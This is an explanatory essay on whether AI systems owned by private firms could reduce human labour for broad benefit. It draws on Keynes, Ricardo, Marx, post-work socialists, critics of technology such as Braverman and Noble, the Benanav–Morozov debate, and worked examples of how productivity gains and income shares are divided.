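# Can AI built by capitalist firms reduce the need for human labour for everyone's benefit?

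## What would it mean for a company's AI to serve an anti-capitalist end?

The most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, known as frontier systems, come mostly from private companies. Firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build them with investors' money, own them, and sell access to them for profit. These systems can do more and more of the work that people are now paid to do. Socialists and other critics of capitalism have long wanted to reduce the amount of work people must do to live, but the systems that might make this possible belong to the kind of firm they object to.

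Whether a company's AI could serve an anti-capitalist purpose depends partly on facts about wages, prices and politics, and partly on what that purpose is. People often misunderstand each other on this question because both "capitalism" and "reducing the need for labour" can mean several things.

### Capitalism and socialism

Capitalism has no generally accepted definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) lists features that many would accept, such as private ownership of productive assets, hired labour, markets and production for profit, but adds that each has individually existed for a very long time. Some theorists also use the word for a whole social order, including the unpaid care work the economy depends on.

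Three features of capitalism matter most for arguments about AI. Private owners hold most of the productive assets, meaning the land, factories, machines and software that people use to make things, including trained AI models and the data centres that run them. Those owners produce to make a profit. And most people own too little to live on, so they depend on wages, which is why a labour-saving machine can frighten the people whose labour it saves. Karl Marx argued that workers are free to refuse any particular employer but must work for someone, because they own nothing else they could live on.

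Socialism differs from capitalism mainly in ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* sets the minimum condition that the bulk of the means of production is under social, democratic control. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that market socialists would keep wage labour, profit-seeking firms and extensive markets, while other socialists think a system with all of these is hardly distinguishable from capitalism. State ownership alone does not meet the minimum condition. If a government took over the AI companies without answering to the people who work in the economy, the result would be statism rather than socialism.

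### Four meanings of "reducing the need for labour"

A machine can reduce the hours of work needed for each unit of output, which raises productivity, or output per hour of work. Raising productivity is not anti-capitalist, since competition constantly drives capitalist firms to do it. Marx made this drive central to his account of capitalism.

A different outcome is that people work fewer hours. Higher productivity makes this possible but does not guarantee it, because people can use the gain to produce more instead. The best-known statement of shorter hours as an aim is the economist John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during the Depression, Keynes argued that the slump hid a longer trend of compounding capital and technical efficiency rising by more than 1 per cent a year. He expected the standard of life in "progressive countries" to be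 four to eight times as high within a century. (Even an eightfold rise needs growth of only about 2.1 per cent a year.) He also expected a temporary period of "technological unemployment", in which people find ways to economise on labour faster than they find new uses for it. Eventually, he thought, people would satisfy the needs they feel regardless of what their neighbours have, and would share the remaining work as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. The fifteen-hour week has not arrived, but people can still aim for shorter hours even if his forecast proves wrong.

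Keynes was not a socialist. In *Am I a Liberal?* (1925) he rejected the Labour Party as a class party, and in *Liberalism and Labour* (1926) he counted it an advantage that progressive Liberals need pay no lip-service to "doctrinaire State Socialism". In a passage reprinted in *Essays in Persuasion*, he argued that capitalism, if wisely managed, could probably be more efficient than any alternative in sight, though it was in many ways "extremely objectionable". He expected the money-makers to bring everyone else into abundance, after which society could stop admiring them. Until then, he wrote, "avarice and usury and precaution must be our gods". He thought the pace of progress would depend on control of population, the avoidance of war and civil conflict, trust in science, and the rate at which capital accumulates. He did not include who would own the capital. This is a real gap in the argument,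 because a society can become eight times richer on average while most of its members still cannot afford to work only fifteen hours a week.

Reducing the need for labour can also mean that a person's income no longer depends on having a job. A large enough basic income, paid to everyone without conditions, would achieve this, and so would a large enough holding of shares. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs wants the highest basic income that a society can sustain, and he thinks capitalism would probably secure it better than socialism. Private owners would still hold the machines and run them for profit, though one might reasonably hesitate to call the result capitalism, since people would no longer depend on wages.

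Finally, the phrase can refer to control of production by the people who live with its results. They would decide what to produce, with which machines, and how much work to do. Of the four outcomes, only this one is anti-capitalist by definition, because it takes these decisions away from private owners. An AI system that a private company owns and controls cannot be an example of such control; at most, it could help people bring it about elsewhere. Liberals can also want shorter hours and an income without a job, and a company's AI could in principle contribute to both without any change in who owns the company.

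### One productivity gain, divided in different ways

Suppose ten people each work a 40-hour week and together make 100 units of a product. Each earns $20 an hour, or $800 a week, and the firm sells each unit for $120. The firm takes in $12,000 a week. Leaving aside materials and taxes, $8,000 goes to the workers and $4,000 to the owners. The firm then adopts an AI system that lets the same team make 100 units in 20 hours. Assume for the moment that the AI costs nothing.

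Productivity has doubled, from a quarter of a unit per hour of work to half a unit. The firm needs 200 fewer hours of work each week, worth $4,000 at the old wage. The table below shows some ways to divide that gain.

| Use of the gain | People and weekly hours | Weekly pay per person | Price per unit | Total pay | Owners' income | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 people, 40 hours | $800 | $120 | $8,000 | $4,000 | 67% |
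| Layoffs and profit | 5 people, 40 hours | $800 | $120 | $4,000 | $8,000 | 33% |
| Higher pay | 5 people, 40 hours | $1,600 | $120 | $8,000 | $4,000 | 67% |
| Lower prices | 5 people, 40 hours | $800 | $80 | $4,000 | $4,000 | 50% |
| 20-hour week, same pay | 10 people, 20 hours | $800 | $120 | $8,000 | $4,000 | 67% |
| More output (200 units) | 10 people, 40 hours | $800 | $80 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 50% |

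The labour share is the part of income that pays for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets. Economists usually calculate both for a whole country, but the arithmetic is the same for one firm.

Higher pay and the 20-hour week cost the owners the same, because both double the hourly wage to $40. With higher pay, five people take the whole gain and five lose their jobs, whereas with the shorter week all ten keep their jobs and take the gain as time. The philosopher Bertrand Russell used a similar case in his 1932 essay *In Praise of Idleness*. An invention lets pin-makers produce twice as many pins, but pins are already so cheap that a lower price would sell hardly any more. In a sensible world, he wrote, everyone would move to a four-hour day. In the actual world, he thought, the working day stays as long as before, too many pins are made, firms fail and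 half of the workers lose their jobs. The total amount of leisure is the same either way, but in the second case it takes the form of unemployment.

If the firm lowers its prices, the gain goes to customers. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. A customer who would have paid up to $150 for a unit has a surplus of $30 at the old price and $70 at the new one. Over 100 units the customers gain $4,000, so the pass-through to them (the fraction of the gain that reaches a given group) is 100 per cent. The labour share does not measure this gain. It falls from 67 to 50 per cent even though the owners are no richer, so a falling labour share does not prove that owners have kept the gain. The five people who leave certainly lose something, at least for a while. If they find similar jobs elsewhere, society gets more goods, but total working hours do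 not fall.

The firm may also keep everyone at 40 hours and make 200 units. Whether this pays depends on demand. If the extra units sold at the old price, the owners would receive $16,000 a week. If the firm had to cut the price to $80 to sell them, the owners would get $8,000. At $60, they would be back at $4,000 and customers would get the whole gain. In all of these cases, everyone keeps their job and works the same hours as before.

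*G.A. Cohen on the output bias* (Chris Bertram, 2024) reconstructs the Marxist philosopher G.A. Cohen's argument that capitalist firms will tend to choose extra output over free time. A firm that uses higher productivity to shorten hours gives up the profit from extra sales, and so loses ground to rivals that do not. Cohen allowed that a limit on hours enforced on all firms would avoid this problem. Bertram replies that such limits are harder to maintain than Cohen supposed, because firms compete across borders and states compete for power too. He adds that worker-owned firms selling in a market might well face the same pressure, which is awkward for socialists. Soviet planners also favoured output over leisure, but they answered to no electorate, so their record is weak evidence about democratic planning. A society could have social control of production without shorter hours, or the reverse.

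Economists use "rent" to mean income above what was needed to produce a good or service. It usually comes from scarcity or market power. If $4,000 a week was enough to keep the owners in business, the additional $4,000 they receive after the layoffs is rent. They can keep it only until rivals have the same AI. Then one of the rivals can win customers by charging less, and the price will move towards $80.

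We can now drop the assumption that the AI is free. If only one company sells a suitable system, it can charge nearly $4,000 a week and the firm will still be slightly better off buying it. Part of that fee covers the cost of building and running the system. The rest is rent, which now goes to the AI company's owners instead of the employer's. Competition among employers does not by itself limit what the AI company can charge.

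### Two theses about who gets the gain

According to one thesis, owners decide how the gains from AI are divided. Contractually, this is already true. *Who owns the AI productivity dividend?* (Business & Financial Times, 2026) opens with an employee who uses AI to do eight hours' work in six. The employer will often have a strong contractual claim to the other two hours and can then choose whichever row of the table pays best. Workers who depend on wages are badly placed to object. *Democratize AI or Make the AI Oligarchy an Inevitability*, a socialist article published in Jacobin in 2025, accepts that AI could serve workers but says this depends on "who owns the robots". People who aren't socialists can agree. *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2015), by the labour economist Richard Freeman, starts from much the same premise and concludes that workers should own part of the capital that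 replaces them.

The strongest recent version is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They accept that accumulating capital has so far tended to help workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers become plentiful, each hammer earns less and hands become more valuable. They put capital's share of income in developed countries at between 20 and 40 per cent historically. Robots that need no hands would break this mechanism. Under full automation, when machines can do every economically valuable task without human labour, capital's share would rise towards 100 per cent. Unless governments taxed capital heavily, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest at the transition, or to their heirs, particularly those who saved and invested the most. In the worked example, total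 pay would fall to zero, so workers could not take the gain as higher wages or as a shorter week at the same pay.

The rival thesis is that competition and politics can spread the gain whoever owns the machines. It doesn't address who controls production, so a socialist who cares mainly about control could accept it and still object to the outcome. Its economic half is the price-cutting already described, in which rivals limit what owners can profitably choose. Trammell and Patel themselves illustrate this with a desert that has only a few oases. If the owners all keep digging new ones, the price of water eventually falls by more than the quantity rises, and the benefit goes to the people who drink it. They think AI would work like this as long as some important goods still needed human labour. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that the economy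 would move much beyond that stage. He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70 per cent. For it to reach 100, either machines would have to replace people perfectly at every task, or the return on capital would have to stay high enough to attract new saving for ever, however much capital had piled up. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it quickly makes last year's AI obsolete and investors need compensation for the loss.

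The political half relies on institutions that force owners to share. The American economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, points to the years from 1947 to 1973, when productivity grew by roughly 3 per cent a year. Output per hour more than doubled, which is the gain in the worked example spread over a generation. As a result, wages rose rapidly for most people without mass unemployment. Baker gives much of the credit to unions, to which about a third of private-sector workers belonged in the 1950s. Baker (2026) argues in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* that even a larger gain need not mean fewer jobs, because a country can shorten its working weeks and years instead. He is sceptical that AI will bring a productivity boom, but his argument is about what could follow if it did. The precedent shows that private ownership is compatible with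 a widely shared gain. But it comes from an economy in which employers could not do without workers, and a union's main threat is to stop work. It is therefore much better evidence about a future in which AI makes people more productive than about one in which AI replaces them.

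## Why do critics of capitalism disagree about using its machines?

Critics of capitalism object to who owns the machines and who profits from them, but they disagree about whether the machines themselves are a problem. Some would keep the machines under new owners. Others think that firms build their own purposes into their equipment, so new owners would inherit some of the old owners' methods. In the case of AI, the first group would want to take over the existing models, and the second would want to build different ones. Both groups can find support for their position in Marx.

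### Ricardo's change of mind

Ricardo had long believed that machinery benefits every class. He thought competition would push prices down towards the lower cost of production, so workers could buy more with the same wages. Capitalists would use the same capital to hire displaced workers to make something else. In "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his main book, he withdrew the claim that machinery benefits workers. Economists have argued about the chapter ever since. *Ricardo on machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2019) lists Wicksell, Hayek and Samuelson among them.

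Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, imagined a capitalist with £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. In an ordinary year his workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. He puts £13,000 towards the next year's wages and keeps £2,000, a profit of 10 per cent. One year he has half the workers build a machine instead. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After he takes his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages instead of £13,000. His capital is still worth £20,000 and, if the machine works, his profit is still £2,000, so he has no reason to mind that he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

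Profit can therefore hold steady while the supply of goods that workers live on shrinks. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harms them was "not founded on prejudice and error". Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), allowed only two cases in which machinery could lower the general level of wages. One was Ricardo's, and the other was a machine that uses up more of the workers' necessities than it produces, much as farm horses eat food that could have fed labourers. AI data centres that outbid households for electricity would raise a similar concern. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell later objected to Ricardo's argument that total output could fall, since displaced workers would accept lower wages until someone hired them. Even then, the workers would still be worse off.

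Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but thought real inventions arrive gradually. He also argued that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and hire again, and that a country that resisted machines would drive its capital abroad. Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, reads him as thinking technological unemployment "very likely" under capitalism, which seems too strong given these qualifications. Ricardo showed that machines can harm workers, and that an employer's profit from a machine does not indicate whether it will.

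### Marx on machines and their owners

Marx was more interested in the length and pace of the working day than in the number of jobs. His chapter on machinery in *Capital Volume One* (1867) begins with John Stuart Mill's doubt that any invention had yet lightened anyone's daily toil. Marx replies that capitalists do not use machinery to lighten work. He divides the working day into the hours in which workers produce the equivalent of their wages and the unpaid hours they work for the employer, which he regards as the source of profit. If machines make food and clothing cheaper, workers need fewer hours to cover their wages. The employer keeps them at work anyway, so the unpaid part of the day grows.

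Marx also gives reasons why machines would make an employer want a longer working day. A machine that runs 16 hours a day for seven and a half years does as much work as one that runs 8 hours a day for fifteen, but its owner collects the profit in half the time. The owner wants the profit sooner because a better or cheaper machine may appear at any moment and destroy the value of the old one. Longer hours also raise output without new buildings. And a firm that gets a machine before its rivals earns unusually high profits for a while, so it will want to make the most of them. Marx quotes a cotton manufacturer who complained that a labourer who puts down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless, while a worker who leaves the mill makes £100,000 useless.

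Marx adds a reason that depends on his own theory of value. If only human labour creates profit, an employer who replaces workers with machines shrinks the source of his profit and must get more hours out of the workers who remain. Twenty-four workers who each give one unpaid hour a day provide 24 unpaid hours. Two workers could match that only by each working twelve unpaid hours a day. Most economists today reject this theory, but the points about idle and ageing machines do not depend on it.

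Those points only partly apply to AI. The chips in a data centre are expensive and lose value quickly, so their owners want to keep them busy. But the chips can run all night without anyone on the premises, whereas a Victorian mill needed people at the machines. The pressure to work long hours would remain mainly where someone has to instruct the system or check its work.

When Parliament eventually limited the factory day, Marx writes, employers ran the machines faster and gave each worker more of them to watch. In 1863 a member of Parliament reported that one person now tended three looms alone, whereas one person with two helpers used to tend two. Marx calculated that an employer could get as much from ten intense hours as from twelve slacker ones. Still, the law did shorten the day while the owners kept their machines. Marx noted that English industry grew faster under the ten-hour limit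 than before it, and he expected the strain of the work to force another cut in hours. His evidence therefore counts against the idea that workers must own the machines before machines can save them any time.

Marx blames the way capital uses machinery. He writes that machinery by itself shortens hours and lightens labour. He mocks economists who treat any complaint about how machines are used as a complaint against machines. He compares them to the Dickensian criminal Bill Sikes telling a jury that the knife is to blame for a cut throat, and asking whether they would give up knives in surgery too. Marx says workers needed time and experience before they stopped attacking machines and started attacking the way employers used them.

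Yet the same chapter can also support the opposite view. Marx says one could write a history of inventions made since 1830 purely to give capital weapons against workers' revolts. He puts the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine, first among them. He also quotes the engineer James Nasmyth, who introduced self-acting tools after the strikes of 1851, cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750, and made considerably more profit. If an employer chooses or commissions a machine to do without skilled strikers, it is harder to blame only the machine's later use.

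### The "Fragment on Machines"

Marx went further in 1858, in notebooks he never published. In the passage now known as *The Fragment on Machines*, he expects wealth to depend less and less on how long people work and more on science and its application. The worker "steps to the side of the production process" and becomes its watchman and regulator. Capital drives this change, because each firm tries to cut the labour in its product. But under capitalism, labour time remains the measure of wealth. Marx thinks this contradiction cannot last indefinitely, and that production for exchange eventually "breaks down".

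In the previous section's worked example, AI cut the labour in each unit from four hours to two. If further automation cut it to a few seconds and prices followed labour time, the price would fall almost to nothing and leave no profit.

The assumption about prices is the weak point. An AI company can charge for an answer that nobody spent any time writing, as long as no rival offers it for less. Land, energy and chips would also still have a price even if no one worked. Trammell and Patel, whose forecast the previous section described, expect owners to receive nearly all income under full automation, which is almost the opposite of a breakdown. Technology may well stop wealth from depending on labour while leaving private property intact.

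Marx did not expect technology alone to give everyone more free time, though readers who quote only his passage on capitalism's breakdown can miss this. He wrote that capital creates free time "despite itself" but always tends to turn it back into extra work for someone else's benefit. In his view, free time will grow for everyone only after the workers themselves take over their surplus labour. They could take over the machines too, since a machine would still be useful if it were no longer capital, just as gold would be if it were no longer money. He thought people with more free time would return to work changed and more capable, though he did not expect work to become play.

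Scholars disagree about how much weight to give the Fragment. *Marx against Marx*, a close reading of the text, argues that the Fragment focuses too narrowly on machinery and is inconsistent with the rest of Marx's thought. In *Capital*, which he published, Marx predicts longer and harder work rather than the collapse he predicts in his unpublished notebooks.

### Those who would take over the machines

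Marx's son-in-law Paul Lafargue wanted workers to immediately take the free time that machines made possible. In *The Right to Be Lazy* (first published in 1880), he compares a good hand-knitter, who makes five meshes a minute, with a machine that makes 30,000. Each minute of the machine's work equals a hundred hours of hers and could give her ten days of rest. Instead, he says, workers labour harder, as if to compete with the machine. He proposes a law forbidding anyone to work more than three hours a day.

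Lafargue blames the workers' "passion for work", which is good satire but poor economics, since people who live on wages cannot simply choose to work less. His better argument is that employers waste labour when it is cheap and improve their machines when it becomes scarce and expensive, so shorter hours would speed up automation. His example is the self-acting mule, which he says Manchester employers adopted because the spinners refused to work such long hours. Marx had already described the same machine as capital's chief weapon against strikers. Both writers thought workers' resistance encouraged its invention. Whether it freed the spinners or defeated them depended on what happened to the labour it saved, which is why Lafargue needed a law to limit working hours.

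Lafargue's evidence that the law would be affordable is thin. He cites an Alsatian manufacturer who called for an eleven-hour limit and said output had risen during four years of trying shorter hours. But cutting a twelve-hour day removes the hours when people are most tired, so the result is weak evidence about a three-hour day. Lafargue is more persuasive about where the labour saved by machines had gone. In the 1861 census, England and Wales had slightly more domestic servants than textile workers and miners combined. Ricardo had listed the demand for "menial servants" among the ways machinery could help workers. Lafargue took the number of servants as evidence that the rich had turned the time saved into personal service.

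The most influential modern programme of this kind is *Inventing the Future* (2015), by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams. The Pensive Quill's *technological utopias nuts and bolts* (2016), a critical review, quotes the book's four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. Danaher (2015) writes in *Demanding a Post-Work World* that Srnicek and Williams want the labour movement to embrace even technological unemployment, because it could free people from drudgery. This post-work position aims to reduce paid work and people's dependence on it, whereas most trade unions have aimed to protect jobs.

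The demands are meant to support one another. With a basic income large enough to live on, people could refuse unpleasant jobs. Employers would have to pay more to fill those jobs, which would give them a stronger reason to automate them. Srnicek and Williams treat "full" automation as an aim, but make exceptions for work such as care, where machines may be unable to replace people or where replacing them would be undesirable.

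Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) is more optimistic about the technology. Bastani argues that information, energy and labour are becoming so cheap that firms will increasingly have to maintain scarcity through patents and monopolies. Public ownership and free basic services could then turn low costs into a comfortable life for everyone. Liu doubts that capitalism would ever get that far, because displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and will accept low pay, which makes expensive robots less attractive to employers. Ricardo made the same observation when he wrote that machinery often cannot be employed "until labour rises". The objection is strong against anyone who expects luxury communism to arrive by itself, but weaker against a programme that begins by raising wages or paying a basic income.

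The French philosopher André Gorz accepted much of the case against capitalist machinery but still wanted to use it to free people's time. In *Farewell to the Working Class* (1980), he argued that large-scale production has become too complex and specialised for workers to experience it as their own, even if they formally owned it. He thought society should keep this kind of production, share the necessary work and make that work take up as little of life as possible, so that people could be free outside it. Someone who dislikes today's AI companies and their products could take the same position and still gladly have an AI system process invoices. However, this position gives up on making work itself free, which many socialists regard as half the purpose of socialism.

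### Is automation what reduces the demand for labour?

In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the historian Aaron Benanav agrees that too many people are competing for too few decent jobs, but he thinks much of this literature gets the cause wrong. He attributes the shortage mainly to slow economic growth. Too many countries built too much manufacturing capacity, markets filled up, and no other sector replaced industry as a source of rapid growth.

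The argument relies on the fact that growth in total hours worked is roughly growth in output minus growth in productivity. If output grows by 5 per cent a year and productivity by 4 per cent, hours rise by 1 per cent. If output growth then falls to 1 per cent and productivity growth to 2 per cent, hours fall by 1 per cent. In the second case jobs disappear, and workers in each workplace may well blame new machines, even though productivity is growing half as fast as before.

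This is a good reason not to infer rapid automation from a weak job market. But the argument covers the decades before generative AI, and the same calculation would give a different result if AI sharply raised productivity growth. The argument is also compatible with the post-work aim. Benanav thinks a society could guarantee everyone the necessities and share out the remaining work without waiting for full automation. In his view, social change should come first, and socialists are wrong to count on machines to bring it about.

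### Those who think machines carry their owners' purposes

Harry Braverman, an American socialist who had trained as a coppersmith, made the best-known modern case that capitalist technology degrades work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he drew on the writings of the engineer Frederick Taylor, who wanted managers to collect skilled workers' knowledge, plan every step in an office, and give the workers instructions. Workers who only carry out instructions are cheaper and easier to replace. Machines could then take over the simplified steps. Marx had described the same sequence in the Fragment, where the division of labour makes each operation more mechanical until "a mechanism can step into their places".

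Deskilling is a real tendency, but new machinery also creates skilled jobs in design, programming and repair. In *Capital*, Marx noticed a "superior class" of engineers and mechanics in the factories, though he thought it numerically unimportant. In many industries, the number of such workers is now significant. Braverman's deskilling argument is more convincing about a particular trade at a particular time than as a general law about work.

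The historian David Noble studied machine tools, which cut metal parts, because managers had a choice about how to automate them. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to do this. In record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the movements, which the tool then repeated. In numerical control, programmers prepared the instructions from drawings, away from the shop floor. Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers favoured numerical control partly because it took control of the work away from machinists. The US Air Force, which paid for much of the development, also favoured numerical control.

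The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, an essay by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, summarises Noble as having shown that capital "systematically" chose methods which moved knowledge from workers to managers, even at some loss of efficiency. Noble's study of one industry cannot establish that much, but it does show that managers cared about control as well as cost, and that engineering alone did not determine their choice, since another method also worked. But numerical control had technical advantages too. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, and a machinist cannot record a cut that is too difficult to make by hand. The equipment also did not determine who would use it. Machinists still had to watch for and correct errors, and some firms later taught them to write the programs. Noble's study is therefore better evidence about why managers chose a machine than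 about what the machine would do in a factory that its workers owned.

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner made two distinct claims. The first was that people can use the design or introduction of a technology to settle a dispute. In the 1880s, the McCormick reaper works in Chicago installed moulding machines that made worse castings at higher cost. Unskilled workers could operate them, so the firm was able to break the moulders' union, and it scrapped the machines about three years later. Winner's second claim was that some technologies more or less require a certain kind of organisation, whoever owns them. An atomic bomb, for example, needs a strict chain of command.

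A chatbot's tone, its refusals and the logs it keeps for an employer are design choices that a new owner could change. The enormous data centre needed to train a frontier model is more like Langdon Winner's example of the atom bomb, in that only a large organisation can run it, though that organisation could be public. A socialist who wants small, self-governing workplaces has more reason to worry about needing a large organisation than one who is content with a democratic state.

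The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli applies this tradition to AI. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), he argues that AI imitates the way people have organised work and shared knowledge more than it imitates an individual brain. In an earlier article, *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, he traced one of the Fragment's best-known phrases to the socialist William Thompson, who warned in 1824 that knowledge could become a power hostile to workers once it was separated from them and built into machines. Language models fit this description well, since companies trained them on text that millions of people wrote. But the argument can support taking over the models as easily as rejecting them, because if they contain knowledge that the public produced, the public has a stronger claim to own them.

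### Better jobs or less work?

If people can choose how machines are designed, they need some idea of what they want the machines to do. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on a long history of technology in *Power and Progress* (2023) to argue for AI that makes workers more useful and gives them new tasks. They distrust what they call "so-so automation", which replaces workers without raising productivity much. They also reject a basic income as defeatist, because they think people need good jobs for status and purpose as well as money.

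The economist David Spencer objects that Acemoglu and Johnson defend workers' interest in meaningful jobs but say almost nothing about their interest in shorter hours. He wants AI to reduce the hours of work and improve its quality. People might then find outside work some of the purpose and respect they now get from their jobs. He also criticises post-work writers for overstating how bad work is, since a good job can be worth having for its own sake. He thinks Acemoglu and Johnson's reforms don't go far enough, because employers who answer to shareholders will keep choosing AI that cuts costs. In his view, workers would need to own productive assets and direct the technology themselves.

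Spencer is right that good jobs and short hours are compatible, and that a plan for AI should cover both. He is less convincing when he suggests that even so-so automation could help by giving workers more time. Acemoglu and Johnson's main example is the self-service checkout, which they say is no more productive than a cashier and passes the cashier's work to customers. Such a machine saves the shop some wages but saves society hardly any time, so there is little extra leisure to share. It might still be worth having if it replaced a miserable or dangerous task. A large cut in hours would require highly productive automation, which Acemoglu and Johnson would also welcome more readily.

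### Who decides what the machines are for?

Benanav has since proposed institutions that could make such choices, in two essays in *New Left Review*. Morozov summarises the plan before criticising it. Benanav wants an economy that weighs several aims, including free time, care, the quality of work and the environment, rather than pursuing profit, as capitalist firms do, or output, as Soviet planners did. He does not think anyone can reduce these aims to a single number, so people would have to decide politically how to balance them and revise that balance as they learn.

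The economy would use two kinds of money. Individuals would receive credits, including a basic income, which they could spend but not trade. Firms and public bodies would use separate points, only for production and investment. Firms would still compete, but they could not keep profits and invest them as they liked. Democratically run Investment Boards would distribute the points among projects. A public system of statistics and models, the Data Matrix, would show the consequences of each option, such as what else the country must give up to build a given number of homes and cut the working week by a given amount. In the worked example, the owner would no longer choose among higher pay, lower prices and a 20-hour week.

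Morozov objects that the plan treats technology as a neutral tool to which citizens apply values they have already formed. He argues that AI changes the people who are supposed to judge it. Nobody voted on whether talking to chatbots should become part of ordinary life, or decided in advance what this would mean for teaching, authorship or friendship. People are forming their views on these matters while they use the products, and the companies' design decisions influence what users come to want. A board could require a model to be fair, private and energy-efficient, and its users might still feel that it was designed without consulting them.

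Morozov would therefore rely less on boards and more on experiments. A city might run open models trained on public documents, under rules set by residents, for use in schools and clinics. Archivists might build models for endangered languages with the communities that speak them. People would learn which uses they valued by living with these systems, and would change or abandon the rest. Morozov wants socialism to offer new abilities and ways of living, as entrepreneurs claim to do, as well as a fairer division of what companies have already made.

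A defender of Benanav could reply that the plan already assumes that values change with experience, and that it sets aside public money for a "Free Sector" in which artists, movements and associations can try out new ways of living. Morozov acknowledges both points, but thinks the new values would still flow in one direction, from this sector to the boards and then to production. But boards could presumably fund experiments inside workplaces too. The defender could also say that the circularity Morozov describes affects every way of governing technology, including his own, since the residents who judge a city's model will also have been changed by using it. People's tastes have always depended partly on what was available, and it still makes sense for them to vote on roads or schools.

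Morozov's experiments would also need chips, electricity and skilled staff. When these run short, somebody has to choose between the city's model and the archivists', and decide when to stop a failing project. Benanav designed his Investment Boards to make this kind of decision.

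## If machines can do the work, does the income go to whoever owns them?

A machine earns money for its owner, but it also changes what other people's work is worth. On the usual account of the past two centuries, that change has mostly helped workers, because wages rose as owners accumulated machines. Anyone who expects the owners of AI to collect nearly all the income has to explain why this would stop.

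### Why accumulating machines has raised wages

Each machine earns less as machines become plentiful, like the hammers in Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay. Whether capital's total income grows or shrinks depends on how fast those earnings fall. If machines are nearly useless without people to operate them, an investor who buys another one reduces the other owners' income by more than she earns from it, and the total shrinks. If machines stay useful without extra people, the other owners lose little and the total grows.

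Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily producers replace labour with capital when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2. Accumulating capital raises capital's share of income when the elasticity is above one and lowers it when the elasticity is below one.

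A standard formula for output makes this exact:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. The number a sets how much weight capital has, and r sets how easily capital and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If markets are competitive, capital's share of income is aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r).

If a is one third and we start with one unit each of capital and labour, output is 1 and the owners get a third of it. Now suppose the capital grows tenfold while the number of workers and the technology stay the same.

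| Case | Output | Capital share | Total wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 1 unit of capital | 1.00 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 units, elasticity 0.5 | 1.43 | 5% | 1.36 | 0.07 |
| 10 units, elasticity 1 | 2.15 | 33% | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 10 units, elasticity 2 | 2.96 | 61% | 1.15 | 1.81 |
| 10 units, perfect substitutes | 4.00 | 83% | 0.67 | 3.33 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. The two terms in the bracket are 0.033 and 0.667, which add up to 0.7, so output is 1/0.7, or 1.43. Capital's share is 0.033 divided by 0.7, or about 5 per cent. With ten times as many machines, the owners earn about a fifth of what they did before. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and capital's share rises to 61 per cent. Workers get a smaller share, but total wages rise by 72 per cent because output is much larger.

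A falling labour share therefore need not mean falling pay. Even if machines are perfect substitutes for people, adding more machines leaves wages unchanged, though the machines' owners take the whole gain. Trammell and Patel added a note to their essay in January 2026 saying that wages might be very high under full automation. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell illustrates this with Italians, who collect far less income than the rest of the world combined but earn more than they would if they were the only people on Earth.

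Most evidence puts the elasticity below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They also note that most inventions save labour rather than capital, which suggests that labour is the scarcer input. But no industry has yet done without people from start to finish, so we can learn little from these estimates about what would happen if one did. Even in American computers and electronics, Trammell said in an interview with Patel, capital receives only about half the income once the whole supply chain is counted.

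### How machines can lower wages

In the formula above, extra capital never reduces wages. Wages can fall only if machines take over work that people used to do, which economists study by dividing production into tasks.

Imagine an economy with six tasks, all of them necessary, on which customers always spend equal amounts. People do four of the tasks and machines do two. There are as many machine hours as human hours, and an hour of either gets the same amount done. Workers receive four sixths of the income, so if output is worth 100, they get 67 and the owners get 33. Since the hours are equal, an hour of machine time costs half as much as an hour of labour.

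An invention then lets machines do one of the four human tasks. Firms switch immediately because machines are cheaper. Output rises to 106, because machines and people are now spread more evenly across the tasks. But workers now do only half the tasks, so they receive half the income, or 53. Their total pay falls by 21 per cent, while the owners' income rises by 59 per cent.

This is close to the worry that made Ricardo change his mind about machinery, though his reasoning was different. The economist Paul Krugman describes Ricardo's case as "capital-biased technological change" and agrees that a strong bias can lower wages while GDP rises.

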